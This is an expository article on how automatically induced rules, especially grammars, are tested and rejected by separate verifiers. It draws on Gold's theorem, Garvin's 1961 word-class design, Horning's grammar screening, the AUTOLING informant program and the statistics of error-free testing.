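# How automatically induced rules are tested, rejected and corrected

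## Why a rule learner needs a separate check

Rule induction means inferring general rules from particular examples. A linguist does it when she listens to sentences in an unfamiliar language and works out how the words combine. Since about 1960, computer scientists have written programs that attempt the same. A popular early task was grammar induction, in which a program receives a set of legal sentences and has to produce a grammar that parses them. *Machine Learning and Grammar Induction* (Langley, 1987) traces this task to work by Solomonoff in 1959.

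Feldman, Gips and colleagues (1969) give a small example in *Grammatical Complexity and Inference*, a Stanford memo. They want a program to learn from the strings car, cdr, caar, cdadr and cddadadr that each string is a c, then any sequence of a's and d's, then an r. This rule covers the five examples and infinitely many other strings, such as cadr and cdddr. The rule is useful because it extends to these other strings, but it can be wrong about them, since nobody has checked them yet.

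Many systems therefore split the work between two components. The lower-level *learner* proposes rules from examples, or writes programs that implement them. The higher-level *verifier*, which can be a program, a proof checker, a statistical test or a person, tests each proposal and then keeps, blocks or revises it. A *candidate rule* is one that the learner has proposed and the verifier has not yet accepted. The *blocking criterion* is the stated condition under which the verifier blocks a candidate, such as a single failed test or more than a fixed number of exceptions.

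A rule *overgeneralises* when it covers cases it should not, and *undergeneralises* when it misses cases it should cover. A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a wrong rule, and a *false rejection* when it blocks a right one. It can avoid all false acceptances by blocking every rule, or all false rejections by accepting every rule, so a figure for one error means little without the other.

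### A bad rule from four good sentences

Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, a review of early language-learning programs and the theory behind them, shows overgeneralisation with four sentences. ("Hottentots" is an old colonial name for the Khoikhoi of southern Africa, which many people now find offensive.)

- Hottentots must survive.
- Hottentots must fish.
- Hottentots eat fish.
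- Hottentots eat rabbits.

Suppose the learner puts words that share a context into the same class, which linguists call distributional analysis. "Must" and "eat" both occur between "Hottentots" and "fish", so they form one class. "Survive", "fish" and "rabbits" all follow a member of that class, so they form a second. The resulting rule is "Hottentots" followed by a word from the first class and then a word from the second. It generates the four sentences the learner started from and two new ones, "Hottentots must rabbits" and "Hottentots eat survive".

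The error arises because "fish" is a verb in one sentence and a noun in the other. The same kind of grouping can also produce a good rule. From "He smokes grass", "He mows grass", "She smokes grass" and "She smokes tobacco", it yields eight sentences, all grammatical English. The learner took the same steps both times, so auditing those steps would not separate the good rule from the bad one. A separate check has to examine the sentences each rule generates.

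Even a more careful learner would benefit from a check. Pinker describes an extremely conservative one, which merges two words only if the rest of their sentences match exactly. It makes far fewer errors of this sort, but it would still merge "must" and "eat" here, because the two sentences about fish differ in nothing else. It also needs a sample full of near-duplicate sentences. Without them it undergeneralises, and in the worst case it ends up with a separate rule for every sentence. A learner that merges words more readily needs less data but makes more errors. Pinker found it hard to see an ideal setting between the two, and he reported that researchers had ended up adding back-up techniques to their learners. A verifier is one such back-up. If it catches most of the bad rules, the learner can merge words more readily.

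### What sentences alone cannot rule out

E. Mark Gold gave the classic answer to what evidence this checking requires, for grammars, in his 1967 paper on language identification.

In Gold's set-up, the target is one language from a class of possible languages. The learner receives an endless sequence of strings, one at a time, and guesses a grammar after each. Gold compared two kinds of evidence. A *text* contains only sentences of the language, in any order, and every sentence eventually appears. An *informant* supplies both sentences and non-sentences, correctly labelled. (In practice an informant is usually a speaker of the language who answers whether a string is acceptable.) The labelled non-sentences are *negative evidence*, meaning information that a case is not an instance of the thing to be learned.

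The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, after finitely many steps, it settles on a correct grammar and never changes it again. The definition does not require the learner to know when this has happened, and Pinker points out that it cannot know, because the next string could always force it to change its grammar.

With an informant, a crude strategy eventually succeeds. The learner goes through a list of every grammar in the class and keeps the first one that agrees with all the strings so far. A wrong grammar either fails to generate some real sentence or generates some non-sentence. The learner eventually receives that string with its label, and it serves as a *counterexample*, a single case that shows the candidate to be wrong. The learner therefore rejects every wrong grammar ahead of the correct one after finitely many steps, and never has reason to reject the correct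 one. However, the strategy is impractically slow. In Pinker's example, which uses grammars of the simplest infinite type with seven words and seven internal states, the learner would have to test more than 10^100 candidates before moving on to anything more complex.

A learner given only a text, meaning a sequence of strings from the language, may not identify that language. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short proof, which a toy example can illustrate. The first language contains "old" and "very old", the second adds "very very old", and each later language allows one more "very" than the last. One further language allows any number of them. An adversary gives the learner strings from the first language until it guesses that language, then strings from the second until it guesses the second, and so on.

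If the learner ever guesses the unlimited language, the adversary stops adding new strings and repeats the current stock forever. The true language is then smaller than the guess, but every string that arrives is consistent with the guess. If the learner never guesses the unlimited language, the adversary keeps adding new strings. Together they form a complete text for the unlimited language, and the learner changes its guess forever. Every strategy therefore fails on some language in the class. Pinker quotes Gold's summary of what happens when a learner guesses too large a language from a text: "the sample will never tell you you're wrong".

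Much larger classes of languages are learnable from an informant than from a text. According to Gold's abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the whole class of context-sensitive languages is learnable from an informant, but even the much simpler class of regular languages is not learnable from a text. Pinker provisionally places human languages in the context-sensitive class.

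In Gold's theorem, a class of languages is unlearnable because its languages are nested inside one another, as in the "very" example, and not because any single language is complicated. A class with only one language, however complicated, is learnable because the learner can always guess that language. An infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence is also learnable. Giving the learner a bias or a better memory does not make an unlearnable class learnable, because the proof covers every possible learner. People often overstate the theorem, and Johnson's examples from cognitive science include the claim that Gold proved languages with complicated grammars to be unlearnable.

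A preference for simple rules does not help the learner either. A grammar that generates every possible string of words is very simple and fits every text, so a learner that tries simple grammars first will stop there whenever the true grammar is more complex. Extra information does help, and Pinker reviews several results that show how. If the learner can compute a time by which all sentences up to a given length must have appeared, then any short string still missing is a non-sentence, which gives the learner indirect negative evidence. If the rules of the grammar apply with fixed probabilities, and the learner knows in advance how likely each grammar is, it can converge on the most probable correct grammar from sentences alone. These methods get around Gold's theorem, but they depend on assumptions about where the sentences come from, and a learner that has only the sentences is badly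 placed to check those assumptions.

In Gold's setting, a separate verifier does not escape the problem, because judging a proposal is no easier than coming up with one. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues proved this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). Their verifier has to decide whether a language model ever produces a false statement. It receives an endless stream of true statements and can check whether any given statement is among the model's outputs. Such a verifier can succeed in the limit exactly when a learner could have identified the language in the limit from the same stream. In the toy example, a verifier that has only seen strings with at most five "very"s cannot tell whether a string with nine is wrong or just hasn't come up yet.

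With labelled false statements added, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages. The verifier still succeeds only in the limit, with no signal that it has reached the right verdict, and the model assumes that every statement is either true or false. But the practical lesson, which seems logically right to me, is that separating the verifier from the learner does not help here by itself, and that the verifier needs evidence that the learner's examples did not contain.

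### Hypothesis, deduction, test

A verifier can get such evidence by working out what a candidate rule implies and checking those implications. Feldman, Gips, James Horning and Stephen Reder described grammar learning this way in their 1969 memo. They called it hypothetico-deductive-empirical inference: form a hypothesis, deduce conclusions about the data from it, and test whether they hold. For grammars, the hypothesis is a grammar rule, a deduction is a derivation (the step-by-step production of a string by the rules), and the data are the sample strings. They thought this described scientific method in general. They preferred to keep the word "induction" for statistical inference, complaining that people used it in so many ways that it was becoming meaningless.

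A verifier can test a candidate grammar in two directions, and each catches a different error. It can check that the grammar derives each known sentence. This catches undergeneralisation, but a grammar that generates every possible string also passes. Or it can use a rule to derive a new string, such as "Hottentots must rabbits", and find out whether that string is acceptable. This catches overgeneralisation, but it needs a source of answers outside the sample.

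### How many tests a rule has to pass

Suppose a candidate rule is wrong in a share q of cases. A case drawn at random exposes the error with probability q, so if the verifier draws n cases independently, the rule passes all of them with probability (1−q)^n.

A rule that is wrong in 5% of cases has a 0.95^58, or about 5.1%, chance of passing all of 58 tests, and about a 4.8% chance of passing all of 59. So a rule must pass at least 59 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it is wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives the same figure for factory samples. Its general formula is n = ln(1−C)/ln(R), rounded up, where n is the number of tests, C is the confidence and R is the share of cases that must be right.

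Stricter limits on the error rate require many more trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 error-free trials for an error rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, all at 95% confidence. Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the upper 95% limit on the rate of a complication that has not occurred in n operations as about 3/n, provided n is above 30. A hundred operations without a complication are therefore compatible with a complication rate of nearly 3%.

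The 95% describes the test, but it is easily misread as the chance that an accepted rule is good. If a learner proposes a thousand rules that are each wrong in 5% of cases, about 48 of them will pass all 59 tests. The test also rejects rules that many users would be happy with. A rule wrong in only 1% of cases has about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 tests. Allowing a few failures makes the test less likely to reject such rules, but requires more tests and a different bound.

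This arithmetic assumes that the verifier draws its cases independently and from the population in which the rule will be used. The Hottentots rule shows why the second condition matters. Two of its six sentences are bad, so if the verifier draws at random from what the rule generates and asks a speaker about each sentence, q is one third and eight clean tests would be enough for 95% confidence. If the verifier instead draws from recordings of what speakers say, it will never draw "Hottentots must rabbits", and the rule can pass thousands of tests. The learner's own examples can't test the rule either, because the rule already fits them. Experimenters therefore set aside *held-out data*, examples they keep from the learner and use only for testing.

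Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, raised the same difficulty for software. By the standard formula, 45 clean tests give 90% confidence that a program succeeds at least 95% of the time, but Hamlet thought 45 was far too few. The tests also have to follow the pattern of actual use, which is often unknown. Uniformly random input is a poor substitute because it looks very little like a real radar signal or payroll file. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) extends the statistics to cases where the test inputs differ from those in deployment, but the difference must be known.

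Hamlet's more serious objection was that for some programs no distribution of test inputs is the right one. A large program may consist mostly of special cases, written under different circumstances, so that good behaviour on one input predicts nothing about the next. The same objection applies to an induced rule with many separate exceptions, and drawing more test inputs from the common cases does not answer it.

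## Garvin's evaluation routines for word classes, 1961

The linguist Paul Garvin, of the Ramo-Wooldridge Laboratories in California, wanted a program that could find the word classes of a language from text alone. His design, in *Automatic Linguistic Analysis* (Garvin, 1961), starts without a dictionary or grammar and produces a printed list of every word that recurs in the text, with a code for each word's class and subclass.

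The learner is a set of *trial routines*. Each sorts the words by a different criterion, so the same text yields several competing classifications. The verifier is a set of *evaluation routines*, which accept some classifications and reject others. Garvin calls one round of trials and evaluation a pass. The classes accepted in one pass become input to the trials of the next, and the program stops when the evaluation routines accept nothing from a pass.

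A candidate rule here is a classification, a claim that the words in a class can replace one another in some context. Pinker's sentences about fish and rabbits showed how such a claim goes wrong, and Gold's theorem explains why sentences alone may never expose the mistake. Garvin's verifier has only the text that the learner used, so it needs some other basis for rejecting a classification. Garvin used what linguists believed about word classes in general.

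### First, middle and last

The program sorts words by context, but at the start the only contexts it can recognise are the beginnings and ends of sentences. The first pass therefore counts how often each word occurs first in a sentence (I), last (F) or anywhere in between (M). The word in a one-word sentence counts as both first and last. Every recurrent word then falls into one of seven classes: I only, M only, F only, IM, IF, MF or IMF.

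In the sentences "The dog barked" and "She saw the dog", "the" occurs first and in the middle, so its class is IM. "Dog" occurs in the middle and last, so its class is MF.

Garvin expected some of the seven classes to be large and others small. The large ones are worth subdividing, using the small ones as contexts. If the evaluation routines choose MF as a context, the next pass can find which words occur between the start of a sentence and an MF word, and which occur between an MF word and the end. In "The dog barked", where "dog" is the MF word, "the" fills the first gap and "barked" the second. Words that fill both gaps in the text form a further subclass.

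The program can also build a separate context from each MF word or combine several contexts. Small subclasses can supply new contexts too. The number of possible classes soon becomes enormous, and Garvin wanted the evaluation routines partly to keep it manageable.

### Grounds for rejection

One criterion compares the size of a class with the frequency of its words. English has few prepositions, each of them common, and a great many nouns and verbs, most of them comparatively rare. Garvin generalised from this, assuming that a word's frequency is roughly inverse to the size of its class. A small class of frequent words or a large class of rare words is therefore a candidate for acceptance, and the opposite combinations are candidates for rejection. He gave no cut-off for "small" or "frequent".

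Another criterion compares whole classifications. Adjectives often accompany nouns, and auxiliaries often accompany verbs, so Garvin reasoned that a good classification should bring out many regularities of this kind. His measure of them is *combinatory affinity*, which the program computes as follows:

1. Replace each word in the text with its class code.
2. Find combinations of adjacent codes that occur more than once within a single sentence, and store them.
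3. Search the whole text for other occurrences of the stored combinations.
4. If a combination has the same neighbour more than once in a sentence, store the longer combination and search for that too.
5. Divide the number of running words inside any stored combination by the number of words in the text.

Consider "The old dog chased the young cat". One classification separates determiners (D), adjectives (A), nouns (N) and verbs (V). A rival puts "old" among the nouns and "young" in a class of its own (Y). The sentence then has these codes:

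- With separate adjectives: D A N V D A N
- With the rival: D N N V D Y N

When adjectives form a separate class, the pairs D A and A N each occur twice in the sentence. They extend to D A N, which covers six of the seven words. Under the rival classification no pair recurs, so the sentence contributes nothing unless another sentence has put one of its pairs into the store.

Suppose the two classifications cover 90 and 60 words of a 200-word text. Their scores are 90/200 = 0.45 and 60/200 = 0.30, so the one with separate adjectives becomes the candidate for acceptance. Only the ranking matters, so a score of 0.30 would be enough if the other classification scored 0.20.

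Garvin tentatively added a third criterion, dependence between classes. Linguists test for dependence by dropping a word and asking an informant whether the rest is still acceptable. "We shall make an attempt to describe this" is still a sentence without "shall" but not without "make", which suggests that "shall" depends on "make". Garvin wanted many more tests before calling the relation definite.

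A program with no informant can look for the shorter string in the text instead. Comparing strings of individual words would take an unmanageable number of comparisons. Once the program has classes, it can compare strings of class codes, which are less varied and recur more often. If pronoun–auxiliary–verb and pronoun–verb both recur often enough, the auxiliary is droppable. Garvin thought a classification might be preferable if it revealed more dependences.

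### Why the text had to be large

These tests often draw conclusions from what does not appear in the text. In the two sentences about the dog, "barked" looks like a word that occurs only at the end, but a longer text would soon include "The dog barked loudly". Garvin therefore required enough text that such a gap was unlikely to be due to chance. He thought the dropping test would very probably need several times more text than the sorting by context.

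By the formula for error-free tests, a word that begins a sentence in 5% of its uses must occur 59 times for there to be a 95% chance that the program has encountered it there at least once. Most words in a text of modest length occur far less often than that.

More text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a program reading text never has an informant to tell it "no". Participants made this point in *Discussion on Paper 1* (Davies, 1961), the record of the debate after Garvin's talk. Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at MIT, said that the amount of text needed would depend on the program's intelligence, and that the lower limit would be the number of words a child needs to hear. Garvin agreed about the child and suggested starting with children's books.

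Garvin preferred text to informants because informants' answers are subjective, above all when the linguist acts as his own informant, and their memory becomes less reliable as the questions become more sophisticated. In his design, a person is involved only at the end, when the program prints its results "for inspection by a competent linguistic evaluator". This inspection mainly guards against false acceptance, because a linguist can spot an absurd class in the printed list but cannot see a good class that the program rejected on an early pass. Garvin did suggest that the program could print the recurrent combinations from every rival classification, which would let the linguist see something of the rejected ones.

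### Testing the criteria

The names of the months form a valid word class, since "5 March" and "5 April" fit the same contexts. The size and frequency criterion would nevertheless mark the class for rejection, because it is small and each name is rare in most texts. The assumption behind the criterion is wrong in this case, but the program cannot detect the error because it never tests the assumption. Garvin noted that word counts supported some of the observations behind his assumption, but a tendency across nouns and prepositions is weak grounds for rejecting every class that departs from it.

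The same criterion can also pass classes that merely reflect how often words occur. A word that occurs only once cannot belong to IMF, and a very common word will probably turn up in all three positions. So IMF will tend to be a small class of frequent words, and M only a large class of rare ones. Shuffling the words within each sentence would produce much the same result. Garvin expected his program to recognise a text that was not in a natural language, because every trial in the first pass would fail, but shuffled English would probably meet this criterion.

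More seriously, combinatory affinity favours coarse classifications and so encourages overgeneralisation. Suppose a classification puts every word into one class, X. "The old dog chased the young cat" becomes seven X's, the pair X X recurs, and the sentence scores seven out of seven, compared with six for the sensible classification. Merging any two classes can never lower the score, because any combination that recurred before the merger still recurs afterwards.

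Garvin's design limits the bias toward classifications with fewer classes. The contexts always split the vocabulary, so the program would not propose a single class for everything, and the size and frequency criterion counts against large classes with frequent members. But a plausible competing classification with fewer classes still has an advantage unrelated to grammar. One remedy would be to also score each classification on a shuffled copy of the text and compare the gains over that baseline. This would also help when both classifications are bad, because a comparison of their two scores always ranks one above the other.

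### What Garvin and others ran

The 1961 paper describes a design for a program. The only trials it mentions are "preliminary manual tests", which supported the assumption that the first pass would produce both large and small classes. At the conference, Garvin warned that results would take time. He also said that the design assumed words separated by spaces and a language without extensive inflection, so Russian might need a different program.

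A year later he told an international congress of linguists that automatic linguistic analysis was still in the planning stage, in a talk published as *The Impact of Language Data Processing on Linguistic Analysis* (Garvin, 1964). He set out the plan again in a book chapter, *A linguist's view of language-data processing* (Garvin, 1963). There he reported Noam Chomsky's view that a fixed procedure for discovering the elements of a language is not a realistic goal for linguistics. Garvin replied briefly that people who wanted to take part in the research needed a more positive attitude.

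Pendergraft and Dale (1965) had a general classification program and were still building an interface to a second system, so that they could use the two together for linguistic classification. Garvin returned to the subject in *The Automation of Discovery Procedure in Linguistics* (1967).

A related program did run, with better evidence. *Sentence Parsing with a Self-Organizing Heuristic Program* (Knowlton, 1962) describes an experiment at MIT with 300 sentences of Basic English, a simplified form of English. The program parsed each sentence with a grammar that overgeneralised badly, and chose among the possible parses by scoring small patterns of structure. A pattern's score was the number of times it had appeared in correct parses, divided by the number of times the program had constructed it while searching.

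Knowlton supplied hand-made parses of the earlier sentences, so the scores reflected success and failure. Few of the resulting parses were nonsensical, and most errors involved real ambiguities of English or difficulties that he thought a simple extra procedure could resolve. This shows that an overgeneral grammar can be usable when something outside it ranks its outputs. It does not show that Garvin's criteria work, because they have no correct answers to learn from.

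### Screening out defective grammars

A verifier can avoid assumptions about natural language by rejecting only candidates with logical defects. James Horning, then a doctoral student at Stanford, programmed this approach for small artificial languages. In *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (Horning, 1969), the learner lists possible grammars and scores each one by its prior probability and by how probable it makes the sample. Horning added two tests before the scoring. A grammar must be *reduced*, meaning roughly that it has no useless parts, and *deductively adequate*, meaning that it can generate every string in the sample.

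Only the adequacy screen needs data. Horning proved that this screen doesn't change the learner's guess, because a grammar that cannot generate the sample would score zero anyway. Discarding a grammar with useless parts is also harmless, because the same grammar without those parts generates the same language. Garvin's criteria come with no similar guarantee that what they reject can be safely discarded.

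Horning's smallest example shows how the screens reject grammars. Each grammar produces a string letter by letter, with up to four options at each step: write *a* and stop, write *b* and stop, write *a* and continue, or write *b* and continue. Choosing at least one of the four gives 15 possible grammars. Six lack one of the two letters, and another can only continue, so it never finishes a string. The screens reject these seven, leaving eight before the learner compares any grammar with a whole string.

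The sample then begins with *b*, which two of the eight grammars cannot generate. The next string, *bb*, eliminates three more, and *aa* eliminates another two. The remaining grammar has all four options and generates every string of *a*'s and *b*'s. If the target language contains only strings with an even number of *a*'s, as in a longer run of Horning's, this grammar overgeneralises, and no further sentence will eliminate it. The correct grammar needs two internal states to track whether the count is odd or even, so it was never among the 15.

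With two states there are about 4,000 grammars. In Horning's run with a sample of 11 strings, 304 of them were both reduced and adequate, a cut of more than a factor of ten. He estimated that rejecting grammars that gave any sample string two structures would have cut the number by another factor of ten. Doing so would be riskier for a natural language. A good grammar of English should give "old men and women" two structures, since the women may or may not be old. By Horning's formula, a third state raises the number of grammars to screen to about 16.8 million.

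Pinker reviews work from 1977 in which Wharton also rejected defective grammars before testing them on the sample. The defects include rules that never lead to a finished sentence and rules that loop without changing the sentence. Some grammars also differ from others only in the names of their symbols. A second technique rejects a whole family of grammars at once. If a broad grammar cannot generate a sample string, no narrower version of it can, so the program need not list those versions.

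Pinker reports that Horning and Wharton found these strategies many orders of magnitude faster than blind enumeration. Even so, in one case an IBM 360 computer took several minutes to infer a grammar with two states and two words. Horning found that scoring a fixed list of grammars took only seconds, and that most of the time went to listing and screening them.

In his longest run of the complete program, which took 45 minutes, Horning tried to make it infer a three-state grammar for strings of 1, 4, 7 and so on *a*'s. The program listed the right grammar but ranked it below a simpler one that generated any number of *a*'s. Horning estimated that about two more strings would have reversed the ranking. But the next string started another round of listing grammars, which took up the last two thirds of the run, and the program never got back to evaluating the right one.

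## AUTOLING and the human informant, 1967–1970

Garvin's and Horning's programs had only the sentences people gave them. A program that can question a speaker can make up a new sentence and ask whether it is acceptable. Pinker describes a simple procedure of this kind that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for finding *recursive* rules. A recursive rule rewrites a symbol as a longer string containing the same symbol, such as an adjective A as "very A". Such a rule can apply any number of times, so a short grammar can generate infinitely many sentences.

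The learner starts from an accepted string XYZ, in which each letter stands for one or more words. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Strip off X and Z, and ask the informant whether Y is acceptable alone.
2. If it is, ask about XXYZZ, then XXXYZZZ, and so on.
3. If several of these pass, adopt two rules: A can become XAZ, and A can become Y.

In arithmetic, the accepted string might be (7), where X is the opening bracket, Y is the 7 and Z is the closing bracket. The informant accepts 7, ((7)) and (((7))), and the learner concludes that a 7 can stand inside any number of matching brackets.

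If the language allows at most three levels of brackets, the informant gives the same three answers and the learner adopts the same rules, but these now overgeneralise, because they also generate ((((7)))). One more question would have exposed the error. But a learner that always asks about four levels would make the same mistake with a language that stops at four, and so on for any depth. Pinker also points out that a learner with only a text can make the opposite error. If the text happens to contain no deeper nesting, the learner will end up with a rule that generates only XYZ.

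### Checking a rule by translation

Sheldon Klein, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to automate all the work of a linguist who goes to live among speakers of an unfamiliar language. *AUTOLING*, a 1967 paper by Klein, Davis and colleagues, described a program for this that they were still writing. The informant would sit at a teletype, a typewriter connected to the computer. He needed no training in linguistics, but he had to be able to read and write English and to write his own language in a notation based on its distinctive sounds.

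The design had three main components. One worked out how to divide sentences into words and parts of words, another learned rules of syntax, and the last learned to translate in both directions between English and the informant's language. A monitor program could combine them to test a new rule of syntax:

1. Use the rule to generate a sentence that the informant has never supplied.
2. Translate this sentence into English.
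3. Ask the informant to translate the English back into his language.

If the informant's reply matches the generated sentence, the rule stays in the grammar, subject to later checks. Otherwise, the monitor treats the rule as suspect and tests it further.

Suppose the language is Latin, and the program has seen *puella cantat* ("the girl sings") and *puellae saltant* ("the girls dance"). It forms a rule that either noun can precede either verb, generates *puellae cantat*, and translates this as "the girls sing". The informant types *puellae cantant*. The mismatch shows that the rule omits agreement between noun and verb. *Cantant* is also a new verb form, so the monitor triggers the word-analysis component to update its rules.

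A match in this test is fairly strong evidence for the rule, because the informant never sees the program's sentence, so he can't approve it out of politeness and is unlikely to produce it by accident. A mismatch is harder to interpret. Latin word order is flexible, so he might reply *cantant puellae* even if the program had generated the equally good *puellae cantant*. The translation rules could also be at fault, so it is sensible to treat the rule as suspect rather than delete it at once.

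### From a rejected sentence to a new start

A later version was running by 1970 on a time-sharing computer, the Burroughs B5500. In this version, described in Klein and Kuppin's *An Interactive, Heuristic Program for Learning Transformational Grammars* (1970), the informant had to mark the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words, which the 1967 design had left to the program. He might also have to say whether test sentences produced by the program were valid.

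According to Pinker, the program tries to parse each incoming sentence with its current grammar. At first, each rule generates only one sentence. As sentences begin to overlap, the program groups words and strings into classes, mainly when the same words appear to the left of different items or when matching and mismatching items alternate.

The program then generalises its rules. If one rule generates "she saw the dog again" and another already generates "the dog", the program replaces "the dog" in the first rule with the second rule's symbol, so that anything else the second rule generates can also appear there. If a rule generates a repetitive string such as ABCABC, the program replaces that rule with a recursive one that allows any number of ABCs.

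Left unchecked, these steps would soon generate many bad strings. The program therefore makes a test sentence with each new rule and asks the informant whether it is acceptable. A single rejection is enough for the program to discard the rule and try again, applying its heuristics slightly differently.

If this fails repeatedly, the program asks the informant to correct the bad sentence. It lines up the two versions, looks for parts they share, and builds a *transformation*, a rule that turns the bad sentence into the good one by moving or deleting those parts. For example, if the informant corrected "She picked up it" to "She picked it up", the program could form a transformation that swaps "up" and "it". It tests the transformation on a new sentence and discards it if the informant rejects the result. The rule that produced the bad sentence presumably has to stay in the grammar, because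 the transformation works on its output.

If nothing works, the program discards the entire grammar and starts again from the acceptable sentences, all of which it has stored. This may help because it can now work from all of them at once. Pinker mentions no store of rejected sentences. Without one, the program could propose the same bad rule after a restart and have to ask the informant about it again.

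A skilled linguist could also work with the program, inspecting the grammar at any time and inserting or deleting rules. An informant can object only to sentences the program shows him, but a linguist can read a rule and see that it ignores agreement before it produces a bad sentence. He can also restore a good rule that the program has discarded, which the linguist at the end of Garvin's procedure could not easily do.

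### What AUTOLING learned

Klein and Kuppin's records show that the program successfully induced grammars for artificial languages, including one for well-formed arithmetic expressions. It did less well with English. The English grammar they presented came from the program's second attempt, and Pinker thought it needlessly complicated. It generated a finite fragment of English and also gibberish such as "need she" and "the want take he".

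The program's authors also tried it on other languages. Klein (2003), in *Lost history, Automated Grammar Inference 1967-73*, lists the languages used as examples in an 85-page report from 1968: English, Latin, Roglai (a language of Vietnam), Indonesian, Thai, Mandarin and an artificial language with embedding. He also recalls live, unrestricted demonstrations at a meeting of the Linguistic Society of America in 1967 and at three universities over the next two years. The range of languages is impressive for the time, but we can't tell from a list of languages and demonstrations how much of each language the program learned or how often its grammars were wrong.

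Klein claimed in *Meta-Compiling Text Grammars as a Model for Human Behavior* (1975) to have the first program for learning context-free phrase structure grammars of natural and artificial languages, and the first for learning transformational grammars. His group's 1967 description had acknowledged that heuristic methods do not guarantee complete success.

Klein also reports that Gold looked at AUTOLING in 1973 and concluded that it seemed to meet his condition for possible success, because it had an "oracle" to judge its test sentences. This is a point about the evidence available to the program. Unlike Gold's own learner, AUTOLING doesn't go through a list of every grammar. It builds one piece by piece and might never reach the right one. (Dana Angluin later designed a learner whose questions to a teacher do come with a guarantee.)

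Pinker compared AUTOLING to a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly elaborate contraption, because of its many heuristics, repeated checks, clean-up routines and counters of failed attempts. He also found it a poor model of a child because it scans back and forth over sentences, stores all of them, depends heavily on corrections, and starts over when it runs into serious trouble. Klein and Kuppin, however, were imitating a linguist, who does most of these things.

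Pinker's more damaging criticism was that Klein and Kuppin couldn't specify what AUTOLING could learn. Each heuristic might find a piece of the grammar, but nobody knows whether the heuristics together are enough to learn a language. Success on a small problem also doesn't show that the same heuristics will work on a larger one. Arithmetic expressions are particularly easy because their structure is regular and no symbol serves as more than one part of speech.

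### Why one accepted sentence is weak evidence

The program could generate "need she" even though it asked a speaker about every new rule, because it asked about only one of the sentences each rule generated. A rule that combines ten subjects, ten verbs and ten objects generates a thousand sentences. If 30% of them are bad and the program picks one at random, the rule has a 70% chance of passing, by the same (1−q)^n formula as before.

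Retrying makes the program more likely to accept a bad rule. Suppose its heuristics keep producing rules that are wrong half the time. Each rule has a 50% chance of passing its single test, so the chance that at least one of the first three passes is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. The program keeps the rule that passes, although it is no better than the ones it discarded.

A rule can also become wrong after it has passed a test. Suppose the program has a rule that "Sol hates" can precede any member of a class containing "that dog" and "Maria", and the informant accepts "Sol hates Maria". Later the program receives "That dog barked" and "She barked", adds "she" to the same class, and tests the change with "She scares me", which the informant also accepts. The grammar now generates "Sol hates she", which the informant has not checked. To catch such errors, the program would have to retest old rules whenever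 a class they use gains a member, with test sentences that put the new member in each of its new positions.

Transformations have the same weakness. The program might state the swap in "She picked it up" too broadly, letting "up" trade places with any noun phrase after it. If the test sentence is "He looked it up", the informant will accept it, and the program will then turn "She walked up the hill" into "She walked the hill up".

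### When the informant is wrong

So far the informant's answers have all been right, but Garvin had good reason to distrust them. An informant can answer wrongly because he misreads the sentence, tires of the questions, or judges whether the sentence makes sense instead of whether it is grammatical.

Many speakers misjudge the same sentences. Readers often reject "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they take "raced" as the main verb, but the sentence is grammatical and means that the horse someone raced past the barn fell. Many people accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" until they try to say what it means. Speakers also tend to accept "The malt the rat ate spoiled" but reject "The malt the rat the cat chased ate spoiled", even though it only nests one more clause in the same way. An informant's answers to Solomonoff's questions may therefore change from yes to no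 at the depth where he loses track of the clauses, even if the grammar allows deeper nesting.

These errors matter a great deal when a single "no" blocks a rule. Suppose an informant wrongly rejects 5% of good sentences, independently each time. A perfect rule then has a 5% chance of failing AUTOLING's single test. If the program required 59 positive answers in a row to strengthen the evidence, a perfect rule would fail about 95% of the time. Asking more questions helps only if the program can accept a rule despite some negative answers.

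Asking several people would help if their errors were independent. With three informants who are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But many speakers stumble over the same sentence about the horse, so a majority could still reject it.

A program can also limit the effect of any single answer. Pinker describes a 1967 program by Kalon Kelley, which he considers the first computer simulation of language acquisition. It guessed whether a word named a thing or an action and then received the correct answer. A wrong guess weakened the hypothesis without deleting it, so one incorrect answer would not necessarily have eliminated a hypothesis. Pinker objected that the exercise was trivial because Kelley supplied the program with the right classification.

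### Choosing the question by expected information

*Learning Phonotactics from Linguistic Informants* (Breiss, Ross and colleagues, 2024) combines this gradual approach with a better way of choosing questions. It applies the method to phonotactics, the rules about which sequences of sounds can form a word. For example, most English speakers find "blick" more acceptable than "bnick", though they have never met either. Much of the earlier work on learning such rules used only real words, because it was modelling infants. Breiss and colleagues, like Klein, instead modelled a linguist working with an informant.

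Their learner starts with 512 possible prohibitions, each against a pattern in the vowels of three successive syllables. A word is acceptable if it violates none of the prohibitions in force. For each prohibition, the learner keeps a probability that it is in force, which it updates after every answer. It also assumes a fixed chance that an answer is wrong, so a single "no" shifts the probabilities but is not conclusive.

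To choose a question, the learner generates 100 random words of two to five syllables and estimates the *expected information gain* from asking about each, which is the average reduction in its uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which for something that is true with probability q is −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q). Entropy is one bit when q is a half and zero when q is 0 or 1.

Suppose two prohibitions each have an even chance of being in force, and the informant is never wrong. There are two words the learner could ask about:

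- **A word that violates only the first prohibition.** Either answer settles whether that prohibition is in force, so the gain is one bit.
- **A word that violates both.** A yes, which has a probability of one quarter, shows that neither is in force and gains two bits. A no merely rules out one of four equally likely combinations and gains about 0.42 bits. The average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits.

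The learner therefore asks about the first word. If the informant rejected the second, it would not know which prohibition to blame.

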